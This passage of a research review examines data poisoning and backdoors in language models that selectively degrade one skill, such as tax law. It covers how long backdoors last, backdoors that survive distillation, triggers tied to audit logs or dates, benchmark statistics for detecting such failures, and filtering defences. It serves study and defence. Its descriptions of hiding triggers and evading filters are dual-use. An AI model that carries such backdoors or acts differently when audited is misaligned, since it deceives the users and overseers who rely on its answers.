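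Evidence on failures without a password is more mixed. The 2026 workshop paper *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack* degraded 15 models by methods such as pairing instructions with the wrong responses, and brief fine-tuning then restored between 64% and 142% of their original scores on six benchmarks. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuning taught the model something beyond what it had lost, so these results cannot separate recovery from new learning. Fine-tuning on medical questions failed to repair the poisoned model of Alber and colleagues, but this does not show that the correct facts were erased. They may have survived alongside the planted falsehoods, and the fine-tuning questions may not have covered the same claims.

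### How long planted behaviour lasts under clean training

A backdoor that suppresses an ability stops doing harm once the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues also measured what happened when training continued on clean data.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from English to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | At least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining | Slow, uneven fading |
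| Switching from English to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Attack success near zero |
| Switching from English to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 German questions with English answers | Attack success below 30% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples | Attack success near zero |

During pretraining on clean data, the backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had spread the poison across batches, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause.

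In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-step training run and finished the run on clean text. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered it by about the same amount.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. This soon became rare, while the real trigger still worked fairly often. A tester would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

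The German questions with English answers stood in for the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They worked quickly because they directly contradicted the planted behaviour, which real chatbot training may not do. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that models trained to produce gibberish in response to a trigger still did so after ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these experiments tested a failure tied to a subject, such as tax law. That kind of failure might fade faster than one tied to a rare trigger, because continued training on a broad collection of text would include correct material about tax law but hardly ever the trigger. The effect would be weaker for an obscure subject, which would appear less often in the collection.

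### Backdoors that survive distillation

A planted behaviour does not always pass from teacher to student in distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. They first tested six existing backdoors that made Llama-2 models answer harmful requests. The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of requests in the teachers but on less than 6% in the students.

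De Muri and colleagues attribute the loss to how rarely the trigger words appeared in the distillation data, which left almost no sign of the backdoor in the teachers' outputs. They then designed triggers that combined common words. One of these words alone did not make the teacher misbehave, but it shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour. The student learned these small shifts, and the full trigger then worked on up to about 60% of harmful requests, although the distillation text looked normal.

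Some of the high figures overstate how well the backdoor carried over. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but also with 45.3% when it was absent, so distillation had weakened its safety training in general. The evidence was clearer for a backdoor that made the model reply in French. A Llama-2 student did so 62.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% of the time without it.

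The attacker in this study trains the teacher and can guess which public dataset the victim will use for distillation. This is model poisoning, a stronger attack than contributing text. The study also plants new behaviours rather than removing skills. A teacher that failed at tax law even without a trigger could pass on its bad answers through any tax question in the distillation data. But a student with its own knowledge of tax might resist them, as Jiang's student mostly resisted wrong answers in mathematics.

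### Removing unknown backdoors by unlearning known ones

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes backdoors whose triggers the developer doesn't know. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. The planted behaviours were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative in tone, writing one of two fixed sentences, and writing only in capitals or only in lower case. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by showing it the trigger followed by normal text.

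Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. However, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. In a model whose original developers had planted French and German triggers during pretraining, removing one also removed the other.

A control run on clean text without triggers left the backdoors intact. This may not conflict with the fading that Souly and colleagues observed, because the control lasted only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. The clean pretraining in the table above used at least 3.6 billion tokens, more than 40 times as many.

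To explain why removing one backdoor sometimes disabled another, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. This tended to happen when the removal changed the model in nearly the same way as training directly against the other backdoor. They suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

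The researchers themselves raise a serious reservation. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore odd groups of three words, and an attacker could choose a different kind of trigger. The method also offers no obvious help against a failure tied to a subject, since a developer cannot teach a model to ignore the words "tax law" and still expect it to answer tax questions.

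### Knowledge that never entered the model

Models that never learned a subject provide the clearest contrast with suppression. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

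On a multiple-choice test of the filtered subject, with questions that are hard to guess, a model trained with the weaker filter scored 33.9% and a model trained on all the data scored 43.6%. Random guessing would score 25%. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their general abilities. On MMLU, for instance, the model trained with the weaker filter scored 44.7% and the model trained on all the data scored 45.7%.

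The filtered models' behavior was consistent with erasure. They resisted relearning through as many as 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the same tests on circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of chosen material. Training on Wikipedia text alone quickly undid it. In experiments by Le and colleagues, circuit breaking was the exception because fixed edits to the model's internal states could not restore coherent text. Together, these findings suggest that an ability can resist one method of recovery and still be present, so a single failed attempt does not prove that the ability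 was erased.

The filtered models lacked facts, but they did well on a test of 1,000 questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the passage. A model that never learned tax law might likewise answer well if given the tax code, while a model trained to fail at the subject might not.

### Corrupted documents, lasting damage and deliberate removal

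O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether false information could strengthen the effect of filtering. They had another language model rewrite biology papers in two ways, one with errors a non-expert would miss and one with much heavier changes, and added the rewritten papers to the last phase of pretraining. On the multiple-choice test, the corrupted documents made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject. Otherwise they gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised scores on the subject.

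The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also think that the errors, introduced separately in each document, did not form a coherent false belief. That fits the finding by Peng and colleagues that many texts with the same error do more damage than texts with scattered errors. But the models used for comparison already lacked most of the subject, so there was little knowledge left to damage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how corrupted documents would affect a model also trained on the correct ones.

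Lasting ignorance came from removing text from the training data, which an outside attacker usually can't do. If an outsider adds poisoned documents about tax law, the correct ones remain, and the model will probably learn something from both. An insider who controlled the developer's filter could do more lasting harm. But an outsider may not need permanent damage, because a suppressed ability stays suppressed until someone notices the failure and trains against it.

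A developer who wants to remove an ability has the advantage of choosing the training data, and can filter out documents that teach it. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, but it has to happen before pretraining, and it removes harmless documents too. It also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

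Filtering training data may work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that a smaller model trained without toxic and harmful text was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered one, and was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise facts come from few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. By the same reasoning, a developer could more easily keep a model from learning the details of tax law than from learning to give careless answers.

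Even missing knowledge can be restored with enough good training material. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and expect the supply of suitable text to be the main obstacle. The biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer who found a gap in a model's knowledge of tax law could fill it far more cheaply, because correct material on the subject is public and plentiful.

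## How selective failure is measured and why benchmarks miss it

A developer can't repair a model's failure at tax law until someone notices it. Developers usually test a new model on broad benchmarks, each with one total score that barely changes when performance on a single subject collapses.

### How a total score hides a narrow failure

If tax law makes up 1% of a benchmark, a fall in tax accuracy from 80% to 60% lowers the overall score by only 0.2 points. Scores often vary by more than that by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. When answers are sampled randomly, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

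Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For two models tested on separate questions, the squared standard errors add up. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Each model must therefore answer roughly this many questions:

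n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the clean control and p₂ that of the poisoned model. If the control scores 80% on every subject and the poison affects only one, the formula gives these numbers:

| What the tester compares | Fall in accuracy | Significance threshold | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law alone | 20 points | 5% | About 80 |
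| The whole benchmark | 0.2 points | 5% | About 627,000 |
| Each of 1,000 subjects | 20 points in one subject | 0.005% | About 240 per subject, 240,000 in all |

Detecting the difference in the total score takes so many questions because a difference one-tenth the size requires about a hundred times as many. A benchmark of 627,000 questions would include more than 6,000 on tax law, although 80 would be enough to detect the difference on that subject alone.

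The last row is for an auditor who doesn't know which subject to suspect. At the 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 undamaged subjects would look different by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of subjects, which raises the requirement from 80 questions per subject to 240. Splitting the material into 10,000 subjects would raise it only to about 290, but someone would have to write and check 2.9 million questions.

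Even a list of 1,000 subjects can be too coarse. If the poison affects only inheritance tax, and a tenth of the tax questions concern it, a 20-point fall on those questions lowers the overall tax score by 2 points. A test with 240 tax questions would probably miss a drop that small.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because the models tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If the models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5, the tax test needs about 40 questions instead of 80, and the whole benchmark needs about 314,000. The more alike the models' answers are, the fewer questions are needed. If the models differed only on the tax questions that the poison spoiled, about 3,900 questions would be enough to detect the fall in the total score. If they also disagreed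 at random on 10% of the questions, about 200,000 would be needed.

### Failures that need a trigger

A benchmark of tax questions, however large, will not reveal a failure that depends on a trigger missing from all of them. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automated searches can find such triggers. It used four models fine-tuned to answer science questions wrongly under a particular condition. In three models, the condition was a phrase of one, two or three tokens. In the fourth, it was a system log indicating that someone was auditing the model.

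The researchers used two search methods that change a prompt token by token to make the wrong answers more likely. One method recovered the one-token phrase in 5.1% of cases, and the other method recovered it in 2.5%. Neither recovered the longer phrases or produced a convincing audit log. Part of a phrase has no effect, so partial matches can't guide the search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible three-token phrases.

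For these searches, the researchers also had the models' weights and already knew that the failure concerned science questions, advantages that an outside auditor would lack. A later search for the audit condition caused the failure nearly every time, but it relied on an internal signal that the researchers had identified from examples containing the trigger.

Some triggers are easier to set off by accident. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained models to give worse answers when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and normal answers for 2022 and 2023. The failure extended to years not in the training data. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 out of 100 for 2020 to 2023, 27 for 2024 and 2025, and between 28 and 32 for 2026 and 2027. A benchmark whose prompts gave no date, or a year before 2024, would have missed the failure.

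Rewording a trigger usually weakens it without disabling it. In another test by Fu and colleagues, the original trigger lowered the same model's helpfulness by 48 points, and six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19 points. A tester who tried wording close to the trigger might see a small drop and attribute it to chance.

### What a sound test needs

Measuring damage to the targeted subject requires a control model trained on clean data, because the model before fine-tuning is not a sufficient baseline. The control should also score well above chance on that subject, which the small medical models of Alber and colleagues may not have done.

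A fair comparison also requires several training runs of each kind. Two models trained in the same way on the same data can still differ, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. Suppose this gives tax scores a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between one poisoned model and one clean model then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, however many questions they answer. With five models of each kind, the standard deviation of the gap between the two averages falls to about 1.9 points. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) repeats each experiment with five random starting points and reports the spread.

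A test of the target domain needs questions on material the poisoned documents cover and questions on material they don't, with separate scores for each. If the documents misstate the rules on income tax, a question about one of those rules shows only whether the model absorbed a false statement, while a question about inheritance tax can show whether the failure extends to tax law as a whole.

To find where the damage ends, the tester also needs questions on related subjects, such as accounting, contract law and arithmetic, and on unrelated ones, such as chemistry and poetry. Each subject needs its own score, because averaging them dilutes a drop in any one subject. If accounting makes up 1% of the non-tax questions and its score falls by 10 points while the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.1 points. PoisonForge's spillover measure counts inserted words, so it would miss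 a rise in ordinary mistakes.

A poisoned model may be worse on other subjects even when a test finds no significant difference, because the test may have been too small to detect the damage. A stronger test sets a limit in advance and checks whether the damage is below it. If the clean and poisoned models both have a true accuracy of 80%, a one-sided 5% test needs about 20,000 independent questions per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the poisoned one is less than 1 percentage point worse. Few of the experiments on language models support a claim that precise.

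These numbers are correct only if the questions are independent, and many tests ask several questions about one text. Miller studied DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, and it would take about nine times as many passages to bring it back down. Eighty tax questions about ten taxpayers may give only as much information as a far smaller number of independent questions. Rewordings of one question cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all versions of a question as one unit, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

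The same paper adapts a method for checking the test itself. One check compares two samples from a single model, so any difference the test reports is a false alarm. Another uses models with a known change. To check a test that measures selective failure, a researcher could deliberately damage a model's performance in one subject by a known amount and see whether the test detects it.

Testers can also hide damage by lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always gives its most probable answer. If poison lowers the probability of the right answer from 80% to 60% on every true-or-false question about tax, the clean and poisoned models score about 80% and 60% at normal temperature, but both score 100% at zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise and recommends using the answer probabilities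 directly where possible. Where they are unavailable, testers can ask each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds error.

Writing and other open-ended skills are harder to measure because another model usually grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four benchmarks graded this way. On at least three, a single judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability, no matter how many questions the researchers added. A judge's bias towards one model's style tends to persist throughout the test, so adding judges can average it out but adding questions can't. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a five-point scale. He et al. used a judge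 model in their attack on writing ability, so that result is less certain than the one for mathematics.

### Why attack success rate does not measure lost ability

Most studies of backdoors report attack success rate and "clean accuracy", the poisoned model's score when the trigger is absent. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) still uses this pair. The two figures measure whether a trigger works and whether the model behaves normally without it on the same kind of task, but not how much worse the poison made the model or which other subjects it affected.

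A high attack success rate can even appear in a model that nobody has poisoned. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested attacks on text classifiers whose triggers were a writing style, a sentence structure or an inserted word. They gave the same altered text to poisoned classifiers and to classifiers trained only on clean data. These are the results for BERT on film reviews:

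| Trigger | "Attack success" in the clean model | Attack success in the poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 points |
| Unusual sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Inserted word | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |

The three attacks look almost equally strong when judged only by attack success. But clean models already had "success" rates of 79% to 91% across all the style attacks. Some of the rewritten sentences were so unlike the training data that any model might have misread them. Rewriting others had changed their meaning, so the attacker's label was correct.

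Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's. When the planted behaviour is a wrong answer, the difference is the target damage. However, if the clean model already fails on 90% of inputs, the difference can be at most 10 percentage points.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* excludes existing errors by counting only inputs that the poisoned model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This could mislead when a model samples its answers. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, 20% of its correct answers will become wrong on a second attempt, even if the trigger does nothing. Replacing the trigger with a harmless phrase of similar length would provide a baseline. The method also cannot measure a failure triggered by a subject such as tax, because the subject cannot be removed from the question.

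Neither correction shows that an ability is gone. To show that, a tester needs recovery tests like those used on password-locked models.

### Poison and ordinary unreliability

Unpoisoned models also fail selectively. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model had repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across attempts and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting a group right at least once and getting it right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

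Small error rates add up under such a strict rule. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only an 89% chance of getting all four right. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. Weaknesses in one area are common without any attack, so an auditor who saw only these scores might mistake an ordinary weakness for sabotage.

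Several ordinary causes can produce the same pattern as poison:

| Ordinary cause | What an auditor would see | Comparison that would separate it from poison |
|---|---|---|
| Little training text on a subject | Low scores on that subject, normal scores elsewhere | A model trained on the same data without the suspected documents |
| Side effects of fine-tuning | A subject gets worse after an update | The same fine-tuning with clean examples |
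| Chance differences between training runs | One model is weak at a subject | Several models trained in the same way |
| Sensitivity to wording | Failure on some versions of a question | Many wordings, with repeated attempts at each |

The effects of missing training text can be especially hard to distinguish from those of a targeted attack. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data did badly on one part of biology but almost as well as usual on MMLU, as a model would after a successful targeted attack. Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce performance outside its own subject, which may explain part of the fall in MMLU scores after the attack by He and colleagues.

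*AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models' descriptions of alien creatures are, found that rewording the task changed the models' scores and some of their rankings. An auditor should therefore try many wordings before concluding that a model is bad at a subject. If the model fails on many subjects when the prompt contains a particular phrase, that phrase is more likely to be a trigger, though an unusual phrase can also confuse a clean model.

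An auditor without a clean control can still use a well-written tax exam to show that a model fails at tax law. To explain the failure, the auditor has to compare the model with another, and every model available for comparison differs in more than the poison. Another company's model has different training data, and an earlier version of the same model may have had different data, fine-tuning and size. If the model scores 60% in tax law and rival models score 80%, the gap could be explained equally well by poisoned data, too little training data on tax, or a flawed update.

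If the model repeats one particular falsehood in many wordings, its training data probably contained that falsehood more than once. This doesn't show that an attacker planted it, because widely copied mistakes would have the same effect.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured how much each training picture affected a classifier's output on other pictures. Poisoned pictures generally affected one another more than they affected clean ones, and more than clean ones affected one another. An investigator with access to the training data might likewise look for a group of documents that together account for the wrong answers on tax, then retrain the model without them. This test is very expensive for a large language model, and usually only the developer can run it. It could establish which documents caused the failure, but not whether their authors meant to cause it.

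### What existing benchmarks and surveys record

PoisonBench has a better clean control than most work on language models. Fu and colleagues altered 5% of a set of preference judgements to make models perform worse on one quality when a trigger was present. They trained 21 models on this data and compared each with a model trained the same way on unaltered data. A separate model scored the answers.

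| Quality attacked | Smallest fall among the 21 models (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 19.7 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 11.6 |

Without the trigger, the score for the attacked quality usually stayed within 2 points of the clean model's. These comparisons measure damage relative to a control, so they are more informative than a plain attack success rate. But a short, evasive or irrelevant answer could lower the helpfulness score as easily as an incorrect one, so the results do not establish a loss of competence.

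The benchmark also doesn't break down the damage by subject. Its "stealth" score covers only the quality under attack, so it doesn't show whether an attack on helpfulness also makes answers less truthful. Fu and colleagues did look for side effects of a different attack, which made models mention a chosen name or topic, but only in three models. They had a judge compare the models' answers with reference answers when the trigger was present. A clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of these comparisons on helpfulness, and the four poisoned versions won between 26% and 51%. Phi-2, which rarely learned the planted behaviour, did as well as before or better. The main results give a single figure for each model and attack, with no spread across training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

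ContextBench has a more suitable kind of failure, because its models give wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. However, the benchmark scores the search for the trigger, not whether the trigger also causes wrong answers about history or mathematics. We therefore cannot yet tell from its models how well an attacker can confine a loss of accuracy to science.

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and recorded 34 traits of each, including the amount of poison, the attack success rate and the model's performance on its original task. They found few standard measures that work across tasks, and proposed that researchers use several measures of clean performance where one is not enough. Their list has no entry for the number of training runs or for damage broken down by subject. The baseline for performance before poisoning can be either a model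 trained without the poison or, in fine-tuning studies, the model before it was poisoned. Comparing against the second baseline mixes the poison's effects with those of ordinary fine-tuning.

Twenty of the 65 papers in the review tested attacks across different tasks, meaning they checked whether a planted behaviour still works when someone uses the model for a new task. A paper can do this without reporting whether the poison made the model worse at the new task when the trigger was absent.

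## Tests of data filtering and model inspection

A tax exam can reveal that a finished model fails at tax law, but only after the developer has paid for the training. Other defences, which work earlier or look for the cause directly, include filtering the data, changing the training method and inspecting the trained weights. Most tests of these defences used kinds of poisoning other than targeted capability degradation.

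| Defence | When it applies | Poisoning in the main tests | Tested against targeted degradation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | Before or during training | Wrong labels for one group of inputs | Yes, in classifiers |
| Word, meaning and language-model filters | Before fine-tuning | Favouring a country or an animal | No |
| Gradient filter | Before fine-tuning | A malicious link after a trigger | No |
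| Partition voting | During training | Any added or removed examples | No, but its guarantee covers it in classifiers |
| Defensive poisoning | During fine-tuning | Insults or refusals after a trigger | Only as triggered refusal |
| Reading triggers from weights | After fine-tuning | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer after a trigger | Only as triggered wrong answers |

### Removing outliers

Outlier removal assumes that a model trained mostly on clean data processes poisoned examples in unusual ways. Jagielski and colleagues tried four such methods against their subpopulation attacks. TRIM trains a model, discards the training examples with the highest loss, and repeats until the discarded set stops changing. SEVER uses a similar loop but discards examples with unusual gradients. Activation clustering groups examples by their internal representations and discards a suspicious cluster. Spectral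 signatures scores each example by how far its representation lies along the main directions of variation.

The researchers gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of examples to remove, an advantage that no real developer would have. The table shows the target damage, in percentage points, for four groups of faces with two poisoned examples for every clean one.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
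|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |

On average, TRIM cut the damage from 33 points to about 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18. But an attacker could choose a group like the fourth, where TRIM had no effect. On film reviews, TRIM did not protect the smaller BERT model and reduced the damage to the larger one by only about 8%.

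TRIM can discard genuine examples, as Jagielski and colleagues showed with a small artificial dataset. The dataset had three groups of 20 examples, and they added 30 poisoned examples to one group. The poison outnumbered that group's genuine examples, so the model learned the wrong label. The genuine examples then had the highest loss, and TRIM discarded them. This doesn't always happen when poison is in the majority. It didn't happen in the first group of faces, perhaps because examples from outside the group kept the model close enough to the right answer for the poison to stand out.

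The other two methods removed a lot of clean data.

| Data | Method | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 → 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 → 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 → 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 → 51.7 |

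In the face data, activation clustering discarded about 1,800 of 7,000 examples to catch a few dozen poisoned ones. Losing so much clean data hurt the model enough to cancel most of the benefit. In the film reviews, spectral signatures caught slightly fewer poisoned examples than randomly deleting the same amount of data would have on average.

### Filtering text by words, meaning and judgement

*Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, compares three filters for fine-tuning data. The work comes from LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI. In the scenario, an attacker inside the company, such as an employee, wants a chatbot to favour either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the animal). The official purpose of the training run is to shorten the chatbot's answers.

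The word-frequency filter removes examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a clean reference set. The semantic filter converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removes examples that are closer to other suspect examples than to the reference set. The third filter uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to look for suspicious themes across the whole dataset and then check each example for them. For comparison, the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

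| Filter | Turkey answers: poison caught | UK answers: poison caught | Turkey prompts: poison caught / false alarms | UK prompts, hand-written: poison caught / false alarms | UK prompts, from an existing dataset: poison caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
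| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The first two columns cover fine-tuning sets that contained only poisoned answers, so false alarms were impossible. The other columns cover reinforcement learning on 500 prompts. The attacker had poisoned 25% or 50% of these prompts and also controlled the rewards.

Only the semantic filter caught most of the poison, and it did so only in the turkey prompts. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the original dataset and the UK in 2.2%, which may be why prompts about turkeys stood out more. If so, an attacker faces a trade-off. Peng and colleagues found that facts about obscure topics are easier to corrupt, but a sudden cluster of documents about such a topic may also be easier to notice.

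None of the filters noticeably weakened the attack that used poisoned answers. In the reinforcement-learning tests, filtering reduced the model's preference for the UK, but random removal reduced it about as much. These reductions may be due to chance, because random removal leaves the share of poison about the same and so shouldn't have had any effect. In the turkey tests, the filters consistently did better than random removal.

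False alarms can also become much more common when the data changes. Draganov and colleagues set two of the filters to flag 10% of unpoisoned examples, then applied them to an unpoisoned set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. The semantic filter flagged 13.6% of the set and the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6%. A new batch of unpoisoned tax documents could cause the same problem, because its vocabulary would differ from that of a general reference set. Poisoned documents among them would share that vocabulary and might not stand out.

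In a follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender much more help. They told GPT-5-mini what the attack was, which person, country or religion it promoted, and how they had made the poison. The model checked every example three times, and they removed any example it flagged in any of the checks. In another test, GPT-5-mini paraphrased every answer in the dataset. The poison still worked after either defence, including on models from different families, and the researchers could not identify what in the text carried it.

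This attack spreads a favourable attitude, which might leave traces in almost any writing. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, were much more effective than poisoned answers to arithmetic or factual questions. An attack on tax knowledge would probably need false statements or bad reasoning about tax, which an expert could check. Still, the result shows that a filter can fail even when the defender knows exactly what to look for.

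In the follow-up, training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed the same. Souly and colleagues found that for triggered behaviours the number mattered rather than the share. The results may differ because clean text competes with poison that has no rare trigger. If so, adding reliable material on a subject would be a partial defence.

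### Filtering by the spectrum of training gradients

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning data by how each example would change the model. It computes each example's gradient for the network's last layer, which turns internal states into scores for possible next tokens. It then breaks this gradient, a large table of numbers, into separate directions of change, each with a strength called a singular value.

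The method takes the 16 largest singular values and divides each by their total, giving shares p₁ to p₁₆. It then measures how evenly the change is spread:

spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) ÷ log 16

The result is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. With only two directions, shares of 90% and 10% would give 0.47, and equal shares would give 1. Zhao, Xu and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour from them. The method plots all the scores and sets its threshold in the gap between the low and high groups.

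In tests on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The attack success rate, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. The filter also caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, and when an attacker who knew the method padded the poisoned examples with ordinary text and part of the correct answer.

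The amount of clean data the filter removed varied by dataset. On WebQA, the published scores imply that between 42% and 47% of the removed examples were clean. When the data contained no poison, the filter kept 89.4% of WebQA and more than 99% of each of the other three datasets. It kept 97.2% on average, compared with 79.4% and 73.4% for two older filters that cluster the examples.

These results may not apply to targeted degradation, because every attack in the tests planted the same behaviour, a message urging the user to click on a malicious link. That message is unrelated to the question, so it probably produces an unusual gradient, whereas a wrong answer about tax, written in the normal style, might produce a gradient like that of any other difficult example. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues say that pretraining needs further study.

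### Partition voting

A developer can also limit how much influence any one training example has. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content. The method classifies a new input by taking the most common answer across all the models.

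An added example can affect only the part it lands in, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote, with 70 for the right answer, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other answers. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 24 such changes, the right answer still leads by 46 votes to 44. A twenty-fifth would produce a tie, which the runner-up might win. The general guarantee is:

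number of poisoned examples tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. In the example, (70 − 20 − 1) ÷ 2 is 24.5, so up to 24 poisoned examples cannot change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison contains, so it covers subpopulation attacks that other defences miss, but it can be limited to a small number of added images. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Jagielski and colleagues' most damaging attack on a CIFAR-10 group used 126 images. The vote might still come out the same after such an attack, but the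 guarantee doesn't cover that many images.

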